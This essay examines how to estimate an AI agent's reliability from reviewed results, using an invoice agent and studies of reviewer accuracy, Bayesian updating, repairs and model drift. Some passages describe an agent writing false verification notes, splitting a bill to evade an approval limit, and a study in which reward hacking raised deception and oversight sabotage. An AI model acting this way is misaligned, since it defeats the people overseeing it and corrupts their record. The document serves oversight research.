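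In some recent experiments, people caught few of the errors in AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice.

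Human checks are much less reliable when errors are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had a defect that the available tests did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer's confidence therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. An invoice agent might make a silent error by choosing a plausible but wrong account code, which no software check would reject.

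In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

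Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Participants in both experiments made their own judgement before seeing the advice, which may have protected them. The pathology figure also looks low partly because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

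The difference between experts and novices may partly reflect how much they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and mostly identified fabrications when overseeing its work.

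Effort also affects how reliable a reviewer is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If the invoice reviewer can pass an invoice with one click but must fill in a form to fail it, the form probably lowers the reviewer's sensitivity.

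### How a clean record reduces attention

A system's success can make its reviewers less careful. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking a system's work closely at the start, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is partly sensible, since checking a reliable system takes time and finds few errors. But a less attentive reviewer misses more errors, which makes the system's record look better and seems to justify even less attention.

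Suppose the agent still gets 5% of invoices wrong, but the reviewer's sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 35%. Specificity has risen from 97% to 99%, because someone who looks less closely also raises fewer mistaken objections. The share of failed verdicts falls from 6.35% to 2.7%, so the agent seems more than twice as good as before, but the share of wrong invoices among those passed has doubled, from 1.6% to 3.3%. If the company still uses the old sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimated error rate slightly below zero, as if the agent made no errors.

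Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when an agent really does improve, because people find rare targets harder to detect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students had practised and knew in advance what share of the images would be cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed cancerous cells less often but raised false alarms more often. A good invoice agent would make errors on far fewer than 10% of invoices, so reviewers might miss an even larger share of them, but an experienced accounts clerk might do better than these students, who were novices.

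A visible failure can reverse the loop. One interviewee said that an AI system's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. How long this renewed attention lasts is unclear, but it makes the record after a failure harder to interpret. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and a shaken reviewer's sensitivity rises from 35% to 80%, the reviewer will catch 8 errors per 1,000 invoices instead of 3.5. The agent will seem to be getting worse even though its error rate hasn't changed.

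### Which outputs reviewers check

The record also depends on how the company chooses what to check. Suppose its software flags 10% of invoices as suspicious, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. The agent's overall error rate is 2.9%. A reviewer who checks only flagged invoices will see an error rate of 20%, even with perfect judgement. A reviewer who is short of time and picks only simple invoices from familiar suppliers will see 1% or less.

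Checking suspicious cases first is still a good way to find errors. To estimate the overall error rate as well, the reviewer could check every flagged invoice and a random 5% of the others, then count each verdict on an unflagged invoice 20 times. This works only if the company records how it selected each invoice.

Checks of unflagged work also catch errors that the flags miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one scenario, an AI system flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect. 17 jurisdictions reached the target when people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The additional reviews still helped when the system flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27. These results depend on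 the simulation's assumptions.

### Testing the reviewer

Rechecking invoices that failed the check reveals false alarms, but missed errors are all among the invoices that passed. To find them, a second person can carefully recheck a random sample of passed invoices. Random selection avoids the bias of choosing suspicious or easy cases, provided the agent works the same way whether or not anyone checks it. However, this finds few errors. In the first example, 1.6% of passed invoices were wrong, so someone who rechecked 200 of them would find about three missed errors, too few for a precise estimate. The second person may also miss some.

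The company gets faster results by seeding errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI model to insert contradictions into scientific papers for a benchmark of AI reviewers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might notice such an error because it reads oddly, so the test would overstate the reviewer's sensitivity to real errors. The company can reduce this risk by copying real errors it found in the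 past, but those are all errors that someone caught. It must also remove all planted errors before payment and exclude them from the agent's track record.

Testing reviewers on cases with known answers can change how they review, as well as measure it. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Some images had known answers, and people received immediate feedback on them. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these test images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images, where the share stayed at 20%. The errors shifted from misses towards false alarms. Frequent seeded errors might make the invoice company's reviewer more alert, but the measured sensitivity would then apply only while the seeding continued.

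A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed. If two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 70% and their misses are independent, at least one of them will catch 91% of errors. But if the company fails an invoice whenever either reviewer objects, the false alarm rate almost doubles, from 3% to 5.9%. Taking a majority vote among several reviewers keeps false alarms down but can increase misses. When cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, most of the students' individual judgements on those cells were wrong, and majority votes of seven missed even more of them than the average student did.

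The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 35 errors in the same batch, and 25 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 25 of the first one's 35, which suggests a sensitivity of 71% and a total of 49 errors. Together they found 45, so the estimate is that both missed four. If they tend to overlook the same errors, their findings will overlap more and the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

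In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so the extra reviewers helped. More reviewers of the same kind would probably not have caught the other seven, which were all omissions he had made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined reviews might contain many of them.

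Later outcomes can reveal errors that the reviewer missed. An underpaid supplier will usually complain, and a bank reconciliation may turn up a duplicate payment. But an overpaid supplier may keep quiet, and a wrong account code may not surface until the annual audit, if at all. By then the vendor may have replaced the model that made the mistake. Outcomes also provide little evidence about false alarms, because the company never sends the payments that its reviewer stopped.

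### Work that is hard to judge

A careful person can check whether the agent recorded an invoice's total correctly, because the total is on the invoice. Other work has no definite answer to check against. For example, two competent accountants might disagree about whether a laptop stand belongs under office furniture or IT equipment, and it would be unclear which of them was wrong.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often experts agree on which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, an especially difficult kind of judgement. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, the estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. Some disagreements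 were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's ranking 77% of the time. To estimate this, they randomly drew a score for each proposal, possibly from different people, among researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model they tested matched the benchmark 60% of the time.

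Agreement between researchers is only indirect evidence of their accuracy. If one proposal in each pair is truly better, and each researcher independently identifies it with the same probability, then 53% agreement implies that a researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement implies about 87%. Researchers who share misconceptions could agree this often while being less accurate.

Agreement was also highest on the cases that Baig and colleagues had selected for clarity, so 77% overstates how well experts agree on a typical pair. Each check would provide little information if the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity were each 62%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then divide by 0.24, making any random error in the share of failed verdicts about four times as large in the corrected estimate. A company can at least record verdicts on contested cases separately from verdicts on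 cases with a definite answer. It can also ask two people to discuss a contested case before counting it as a failure.

### Does overseeing AI erode the skill it requires?

A reviewer's ability to recognise mistakes may also decline over months or years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose practice at the task. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which described how automation erodes the skills that operators need when it fails.

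Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy that raised concerns about doctors losing skill after exposure to AI, and an EEG study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite research, co-written by Passi, which found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

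This evidence supports the concern but does not establish the whole claim. An observational study cannot easily rule out other causes, and writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work. The research on developers shows how people oversee agents now, but not whether they have become worse at it. None of these studies compared how many of an agent's errors people caught before and after a long period of overseeing it.

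Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential loop in which poor oversight could affect the agents themselves. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. An invoice agent trained this way might learn to write more reassuring notes without recording the amounts any more accurately.

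They consider the objection that users will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that people rarely study these closely and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust.

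Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and deliberately planted errors. They also suggest monitoring whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adjust their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who knows the company times each check can leave an invoice open for longer without reading it.

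They also suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The invoice reviewer might process 20 randomly chosen invoices a week without seeing the agent's entries, and then compare the two sets. This would keep the reviewer in practice. The comparison would also be a useful test of the agent, because the agent's answers could not have influenced the reviewer's.

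## How much weight a failure should carry

If a colleague rechecks the failed invoice and confirms that the agent recorded the wrong total, many people would feel that this error outweighs one correct invoice. When a system is fairly reliable, Bayes' rule already makes a failure count for much more than a pass. Some models of trust add an extra penalty for failures on top of that.

### What ordinary updating already does

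If a reviewer's knowledge of an agent is equivalent to five errors in 100 invoices, the agent's expected error rate is 5%. In the Beta-Binomial update, one more pass lowers that rate to 5/101, a drop of about 0.05 percentage points. A failure raises it to 6/101, an increase of about 0.94 points, which is 19 times as much.

More generally, let m be the expected error rate and N the combined weight of the prior and the record, measured in cases. A pass lowers the estimate by m/(N + 1), and a failure raises it by (1 − m)/(N + 1). A failure therefore moves the estimate (1 − m)/m times as far as a pass does, which is 19 times as far when expected reliability is 95%, 99 times at 99%, and equally far at 50%. A longer record shrinks both changes but leaves their ratio the same.

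A reviewer who expects 95% reliability expects 19 passes for every failure. If that expectation is right, the small drops in the estimated error rate after passes offset the larger rise after each failure, and the estimate stays at 5% on average. For example, a failure raises an estimate of 5/100 to 6/101, and it takes exactly 19 passes to bring it back to 5%, or 6/120. In the original example, with a uniform prior, the failure raised the expected error rate from 1/102 to 2/103, and the agent would need another 101 passes to undo that.

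The reviewer may instead be trying to tell a sound agent, which gets 1% of invoices wrong, from a defective one, which gets 20% wrong. A failure is 20 times as likely with the defective agent, so each failure multiplies the odds of a defect by 20, its likelihood ratio. The sound agent passes 99% of the time and the defective one 80%, so each pass divides the odds by only 99/80, or about 1.24. It takes about 14 passes to offset one failure.

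If the reviewer initially put the probability of a defect at 10%, one failure would raise it to 69%, and 14 passes would then bring it back to about 10%. These figures assume an accurate check. A reviewer who catches 70% of faulty work and wrongly fails 3% of correct work would fail about 4% of the sound agent's work and 16% of the defective agent's, so an unconfirmed failed verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4.5.

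In this model, a failure that follows 100 passes hardly matters. The passes would have cut the odds of a defect to less than one in a billion, and those odds remain negligible after the failure multiplies them by 20. This holds only if the agent stayed the same throughout, because the model leaves out the possibility that a sound agent recently became defective.

### Making up for one failure

Safety engineers have calculated how much failure-free operation it takes to restore confidence after a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered a nuclear plant's protection system that was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands to shut down the reactor. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets this limit. If one demand fails, the total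 required rises to 6,635.

The total is the same whenever the failure happens, so an early failure leaves more testing still to do.

| When the failure occurs | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1st demand | 6,634 |
| 1,000th demand | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd demand | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd demand | 2,033 |

The second test is longer than the first was meant to be if the failure comes before the 2,033rd demand, and shorter if it comes later. Littlewood and Wright think a failed test should always lead to a harder one. To ensure this, they replace the limit on the failure rate with a required prediction, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. A system with no failures still has to complete 4,602 demands, but one failure now raises the total to 9,229. Even a failure on the last demand of the first test means 4,627 more demands, which is slightly more than the first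 test required.

A failure affects the prediction more because the prediction depends closely on the expected failure rate. By the rule of succession, a first failure doubles that rate, so the record has to be about twice as long to compensate. Littlewood and Wright prefer this kind of requirement because 99% confidence in a limit doesn't show how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

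Zhao and colleagues studied a similar question about driverless cars in 2019. In their scenario, a car drives some distance without a fatality and then has one. The company finds no fault, blames bad luck and doesn't change the car. They asked how much further the car must drive without a fatality before the company can make the same safety claim with the same confidence.

Their answer uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic prior that fits the company's stated beliefs. The table applies their formula to a company that was 90% confident before testing that its car was 100 times safer than a human driver. The company wants 95% confidence in its claim.

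| Miles driven before the fatality | Further miles needed without one |
|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.5 billion |
| 840 million | 14 billion |
| 21 billion | 66 billion |
| 68 billion | 36 billion |
| 98 billion | 8.9 billion |
| 1 trillion | 9.1 billion |

For the claim in the first row, that the car is as safe as a human driver, one fatality multiplies the testing needed by more than 20 because it changes which prior is the most pessimistic. While the record is clean, under the most pessimistic prior, a car that meets the company's goal only just meets it. After a fatality, such a car instead has the lowest possible rate, one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because a car that safe would almost never have had one. The fatality is about 11 million times as probable at the human rate as at this lowest rate, and only a very long run of clean miles can outweigh that.

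The requirement then grows with the clean record, because a longer record supports a stricter claim, which takes more miles to restore. It later falls as the claim approaches the company's goal. Such a claim needs an enormous clean record, because a car that just misses it is hard to distinguish from one that just meets the goal. After the fatality, the comparison is between the car that just misses the claim and the one-in-10¹⁵ car. Those two are much easier to distinguish, so the car being assessed has already driven most of the miles it needs.

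The worst case switches back at about 106 billion miles in total. A car that just meets the goal would probably have had around 12 fatalities by then, so having only one is evidence against that hypothesis too. The requirement then rises slowly towards a ceiling of 9.2 billion miles, the average distance between fatalities for a car exactly at the goal. The ceiling doesn't depend on the confidence the company started with or wants to reach.

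The lowest failure rate assumed possible doesn't affect this method's result while the record is clean, but it matters a great deal after a failure. The invoice company that was 90% confident of no more than one error in 1,000 invoices needed 83 passes to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 100. If the company assumes that no agent could do better than one error in 100,000, a failure raises the total to 764 checks. If it allows that the agent might be perfect, no number of passes will restore its confidence, because the worst prior would then put the whole 90% on a perfect agent, which the failure has ruled out. In the classical analysis, one failure raises the total only from 299 checks to 473.

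Such large differences are a reason to choose the prior before any failure occurs. With the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), an assessor can state prior beliefs in more detail by giving a probability for each of several ranges of the failure rate.

### Counting failures extra

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model people's changing trust in a robot with a weighted Beta update. Each success adds a weight ws to one running total, and each failure adds a weight wf to another. Trust is the first total divided by the sum of the two. If both weights are 1, this is the ordinary update. When they fitted the model to 39 people's reported trust in simulated drones, wf was generally larger than ws.

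If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, then over n tasks the first total grows by about n·r·ws and the second by about n·(1 − r)·wf. After many tasks the starting values no longer matter, and trust settles at

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf).

If a robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, trust settles at its true success rate only when successes and failures carry equal weight. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weight at 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, trust then settles at 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. Someone who updated this way would keep trusting the robot less than its success rate warrants, however long they worked with it.

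This may describe people well, but it is a poor way to estimate reliability. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows around 0.78, so the person becomes more certain of the wrong figure. An invoice agent with a true error rate of 1% would be estimated at about 2.5%, and a company that relied on the estimate might keep paying for checks it did not need.

A fixed penalty can also be too lenient, depending on what it multiplies. If a score rises by 1 point for each success and falls by 1.5 for each failure, it will tend to rise for any system that is right more than 60% of the time. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure affected simulated trust 1.5 times as much as a success, but when the robots were 90% reliable, total losses of trust were only 13% of total gains. By comparison, at an expected reliability of 90%, ordinary updating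 moves the estimate nine times as far for a failure as for a success.

A designer can be cautious without distorting the estimate of an agent's reliability. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that share information, in which each agent's score is its share of correct results in each field of work. Successes and failures count equally. For high-stakes decisions, the system instead uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. An agent with 99 correct results out of 100 gets a cautious score of 94.6%, and one with 990 out of 1,000 gets 98.2%. The cautious score approaches the agent's true reliability as the record grows, whereas extra weight on failures would keep the score too low however long the record became.

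### Severity and cost

A failure that did a lot of harm should not count extra in the estimated error rate, because the probability of an error and the harm it does are separate quantities. A decision needs both. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss per invoice is 20 cents if an error costs $20 and $200 if it costs $20,000. The company has good reason to check the second kind of invoice more often, even though the estimated error rate is the same for both.

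If the company also raised the estimated error rate because errors were expensive, it would count the cost twice. The inflated estimate would apply to small invoices too, causing needless checking. If the cost of an error later fell, perhaps because the bank began to hold suspicious payments for a day, the company could not easily remove the old penalty from the record.

Luck also affects how much harm an error does. If the agent makes the same mistake on two invoices and the bank happens to stop only one of the payments, both mistakes are still equally good evidence about how well the agent reads invoices. People don't always treat them equally. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment with 75 participants in which outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, significantly influenced how participants adjusted their trust in an automated aid.

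The company can still take severity into account by counting serious errors separately. Suppose that in 1,000 checked invoices the agent has made ten minor errors costing $20 each and one serious error costing $20,000. With a uniform prior for each kind, the expected error rates are 1.1% and 0.2%. The expected cost per invoice is then about 22 cents for minor errors and $40 for serious ones. The serious error dominates the decision even though it is counted only once.

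It can be reasonable to give failures more weight, for example when reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, giving each confirmed error a weight of about 1.4 roughly corrects the estimated error rate. The company should change the weight when the reviewer's catch rate changes.

Another is that the company needs a single figure, and overestimating the agent's reliability would do more harm than underestimating it. If each percentage point of overestimation does 19 times as much harm as a point of underestimation, the company should use the 95% upper bound on the error rate instead of the expected error rate. After 99 passes and one failure, with a uniform prior, the upper bound is 4.6% and the expected rate is 2.0%. The gap between them shrinks as the record grows.

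A failure should also count for more if the reviewer has reason to suspect a hidden defect. If the reviewer sees a 10% chance that the agent gets 20% of invoices wrong, and a 90% chance that it gets 1% wrong, the expected error rate is 2.9%. One failure raises it to 14.1%. If the same expected rate came from a Beta prior worth 100 cases, the failure would raise it only to 3.9%. When the prior includes the suspicion, Bayes' rule alone produces the larger increase, and later passes can reverse it.

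### Which failures are stronger evidence

Failures of different kinds can have very different likelihood ratios. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the invoice agent. The last column shows how many correct cases of the same kind would offset one failure.

| Failure | Probability with a sound agent | Probability with a defective agent | Likelihood ratio | Correct cases to offset it |
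|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error on an invoice | 1% | 20% | 20 | 14 |
| Misreads a handwritten total | 5% | 20% | 4 | 8 |
| Misreads a clearly printed total | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 24 |
| Falsely reports that it verified the bank details | 0.05% | 10% | 200 | 51 |

#### Errors on easy cases

An error on an easy case is strong evidence of a defect, provided the case is easy for the agent, because a sound agent would rarely make it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. A reviewer who sees an agent misread a slightly crooked scan may be shocked by an error that is fairly ordinary for such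 systems.

People can also misjudge what one answer implies about another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people revised their expectations of a language model after seeing it answer one question. They found that where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people had become overconfident about what those models could do. A reviewer can better judge what is easy for the agent from its record on similar invoices.

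Running the failed invoice again also helps. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants and gave each variant to the models repeatedly. The five best models had, on average, an 86% probability of answering all four variants correctly four times each. If each answer had independently had a 97% chance of being correct, the probability of 16 correct answers in a row would have been only about 61%. The models' errors were therefore concentrated in certain questions. If the invoice agent repeatedly gets the same invoice and slightly altered copies wrong, the reviewer has probably found a kind of case the agent cannot handle. If it gets them all right, the error was more likely an occasional slip.

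#### Clusters and shared causes

Three failures in a row suggest a common cause more strongly than three spread over a year. Suppose an agent gets 1% of invoices wrong. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets three given consecutive invoices wrong is one in a million. If each error has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, the probability is one in 400. The run is 2,500 times as probable in the second case, so it is strong evidence that the errors have a common cause.

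If all three invoices came from one supplier with an unusual layout, the reviewer may have found one fault three times, and the agent may still handle other suppliers' invoices well. But clustered failures make the passes in the record weaker evidence of reliability. Salako and Zhao found that a system with a given number of failures needs more testing to support a claim about its reliability if some of those failures are consecutive.

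In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), clustered failures reduced some AI agents' trust in a teammate more than the same number of failures spread over time.

Once the reviewer has a likely cause for a failure, the earlier passes are worth rechecking. If the agent ignores discounts printed on a second page, a reviewer who also tends to skip second pages may have approved several wrong payments. The company can recheck every past invoice with a second page. If there are five others, the recheck might show that the agent got those wrong too, or that it handled them correctly and the suspected cause was wrong.

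#### Breaches and false reports

A breach of instructions or a false report can be stronger evidence of a wider problem than a slip such as misreading a digit, even if no money is lost. An agent breaches its instructions if it pays an invoice when it was told to wait for approval, and it makes a false report if it writes "bank details verified" when it hasn't verified them.

A false report weakens other evidence in the record. If the reviewer passed earlier invoices partly because of the agent's notes, those passes are now less reliable. Correct totals do little to restore their reliability, because an agent that makes up its verification notes may read totals just as well as an honest one. An observation can offset a failure only if it is less likely with the suspected defect than without it. The reviewer therefore has to check the notes by looking for a record that the agent queried the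 supplier database.

There is some evidence that different kinds of bad behaviour can share a cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied OpenAI's o3-mini as it learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Measures of deception about its tools and of sabotaging oversight both rose during this training, while both fell in a comparison model that did not learn reward hacking. These results support investigating more broadly after an agent cheats or misreports its work. They do not establish how likely a wider problem is after one false note, since a language model can also write such a note by mistake.

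A failure should also carry less weight if the instruction was unclear. If the company told the agent to "get approval for large payments" without defining "large", an unapproved $900 payment may be better evidence of a poor instruction than of an unreliable agent. The same payment would be much more worrying if the instruction had set a limit of $500 and the agent had split the bill in two to stay under it.

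### Credit for repairs

If the vendor finds and repairs the fault that made the agent record the wrong total, the company should still keep the failure in the record. A vendor that repaired every fault and deleted every failure would always have a clean record, no matter how faulty its product was. Suppose the agent had ten failures in 1,000 invoices, each from a separate fault, and the vendor repaired them all. Deleting the failures would cut the expected error rate from 1.1% to 0.1%, even though finding ten separate faults is a reason to expect more faults.

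Littlewood and Wright give no automatic credit for a repair. One failure is not enough to show how much the fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and earlier research found that these contributions can differ by several orders of magnitude between software faults. The layout that confused the invoice agent might appear on one invoice in 50 or one in 50,000. The repair may also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how harmful it could be.

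In the nuclear case, the regulator proposed instead to treat the repaired software as new, ignore its past and make it pass the original test again. Littlewood and Wright point out that this can be too lenient. A failure early in the test suggests that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard, and the proposal ignores that evidence. Repeated attempts also give a bad system more chances to pass by luck. A system that fails on one in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing a 4,602-demand test, but if it could try 100 times without improving, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

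Their own rule counts every pass and every failure, as if the repair had changed nothing. They acknowledge that even this rule is not fully cautious, because a repair could make the system worse.

A company can justify giving a repaired agent more credit by testing the repair. Suppose 2% of its invoices have a discount on the second page, and the vendor says the agent ignored those discounts. The company can first confirm the diagnosis by checking that the old version got other such invoices wrong. It can then test the repaired agent on 100 such invoices. If the agent gets them all right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its error rate for these invoices, or about 0.06% of all invoices. The company can then reasonably start a new record for invoices with second-page discounts and keep the old one for the rest, provided it also confirms that the repair did not affect how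 the agent handles the rest.

The diagnosis has to identify a kind of case that the company can recognise in advance. Otherwise, after any failure, someone could define a category so narrow that it contains only that failure, such as invoices from one supplier on one day, and declare the rest of the record clean.

Software certification uses a similar approach. According to the interviews in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), developers analyse the impact of a change, and evaluators generally do not re-examine parts that have stayed the same. Regression tests, which rerun old test cases on the new version, help identify which parts the change affected. The vendor and the evaluator negotiate, to some extent, how much the old evidence counts. This approach suits an invoice agent if the vendor adds a separate rule that checks every page for discounts. If the vendor retrains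 the underlying model, it is hard to be sure that any part of the agent's behaviour has stayed the same.

Even a small doubt about a new version can require a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a driverless car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the company to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the company then updates the car and is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more test miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the company had strong independent grounds for confidence in the old version, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

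A history of successful repairs can also be evidence. Software reliability growth models use the intervals between past failures to predict the next one, assuming that developers try to fix each fault as it appears. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 528 occasions over 51 months when a human driver had to take over from a Waymo self-driving car. The models disagreed at first, but came closer together after the researchers corrected each one for its past errors. The best estimate was an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for showing that serious failures are very rare. The latest update might have made the car much worse, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

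## When past results stop predicting future ones

A track record can go out of date even without an update. The estimates so far assume that future invoices will resemble the ones the reviewer checked and that the agent will handle them as it did before. If either assumption fails, past results are no longer a reliable guide to future ones.

### What a track record assumes

Statisticians call a series of results exchangeable if every ordering of the same passes and failures is equally probable. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an infinite series of results as exchangeable must reason as if the system had a fixed but unknown error rate and each result were independent given that rate. The Beta-Binomial update makes this assumption, so it needs only the total numbers of passes and failures.

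Suppose 100 verdicts include four failures, all among the last 20. If every ordering of the verdicts were equally likely, the chance of all four falling there would be about one in 800. A reviewer who sees this should suspect that something changed, but less strongly if they chose "the last 20" after seeing where the failures fell.

People sometimes assume a constant error rate even though they know the system is changing. Zhao and colleagues assumed a constant fatality rate for driverless cars, whose developers keep updating the software. They argued that a simple backup system might provide most of the car's safety and stay the same while the driving software changed. An invoice company could argue similarly if a fixed rule blocks any payment larger than the purchase order. But new driving software also gets into new kinds of dangerous situations, which the unchanged backup then has to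 handle. Similarly, the company's rule wouldn't stop an updated agent that started paying the right amounts to the wrong suppliers.

### Updates and new models

Software reliability growth models, which Zhao and colleagues applied to Waymo's test drives, date from the 1970s. The simplest ones assume that a program starts with faults that cause failures equally often, and that each failure leads to the removal of one fault. If ten faults each cause an error on one invoice in 1,000, the error rate starts at about 1% and falls to 0.5% after five repairs. Engineers estimate the number of faults and their effect from how quickly the gaps between failures grow. Other models assume that some faults cause far more failures than others. In these models, early repairs help most because the most failure-prone faults tend to show up first.

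Zhao and colleagues tested the models' forecasts rather than trying to decide which model's assumptions were most plausible. After each disengagement, when the human driver takes over, a model gives a probability distribution for the distance to the next one. If the model is well calibrated, the real distance should fall short of the predicted median about half the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers corrected them. For example, if the real distance had fallen short of the median 70% of the time, the correction would shorten the forecast.

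That correction treats the next software update as one more in the same series, so it cannot remove the risk that the update will break the trend. If each of an invoice agent's ten updates has improved it, the rule of succession still gives a one in 12 chance that the next will not.

The number of disengagements may fall without the car becoming safer. Drivers who come to trust the car may fail to take over when they should, which lowers the count. A manufacturer that the public judges by this number has a reason to lower the number instead of making the car safer.

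Companies that buy AI models may not know when an update has happened. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. In one study Kaplan cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

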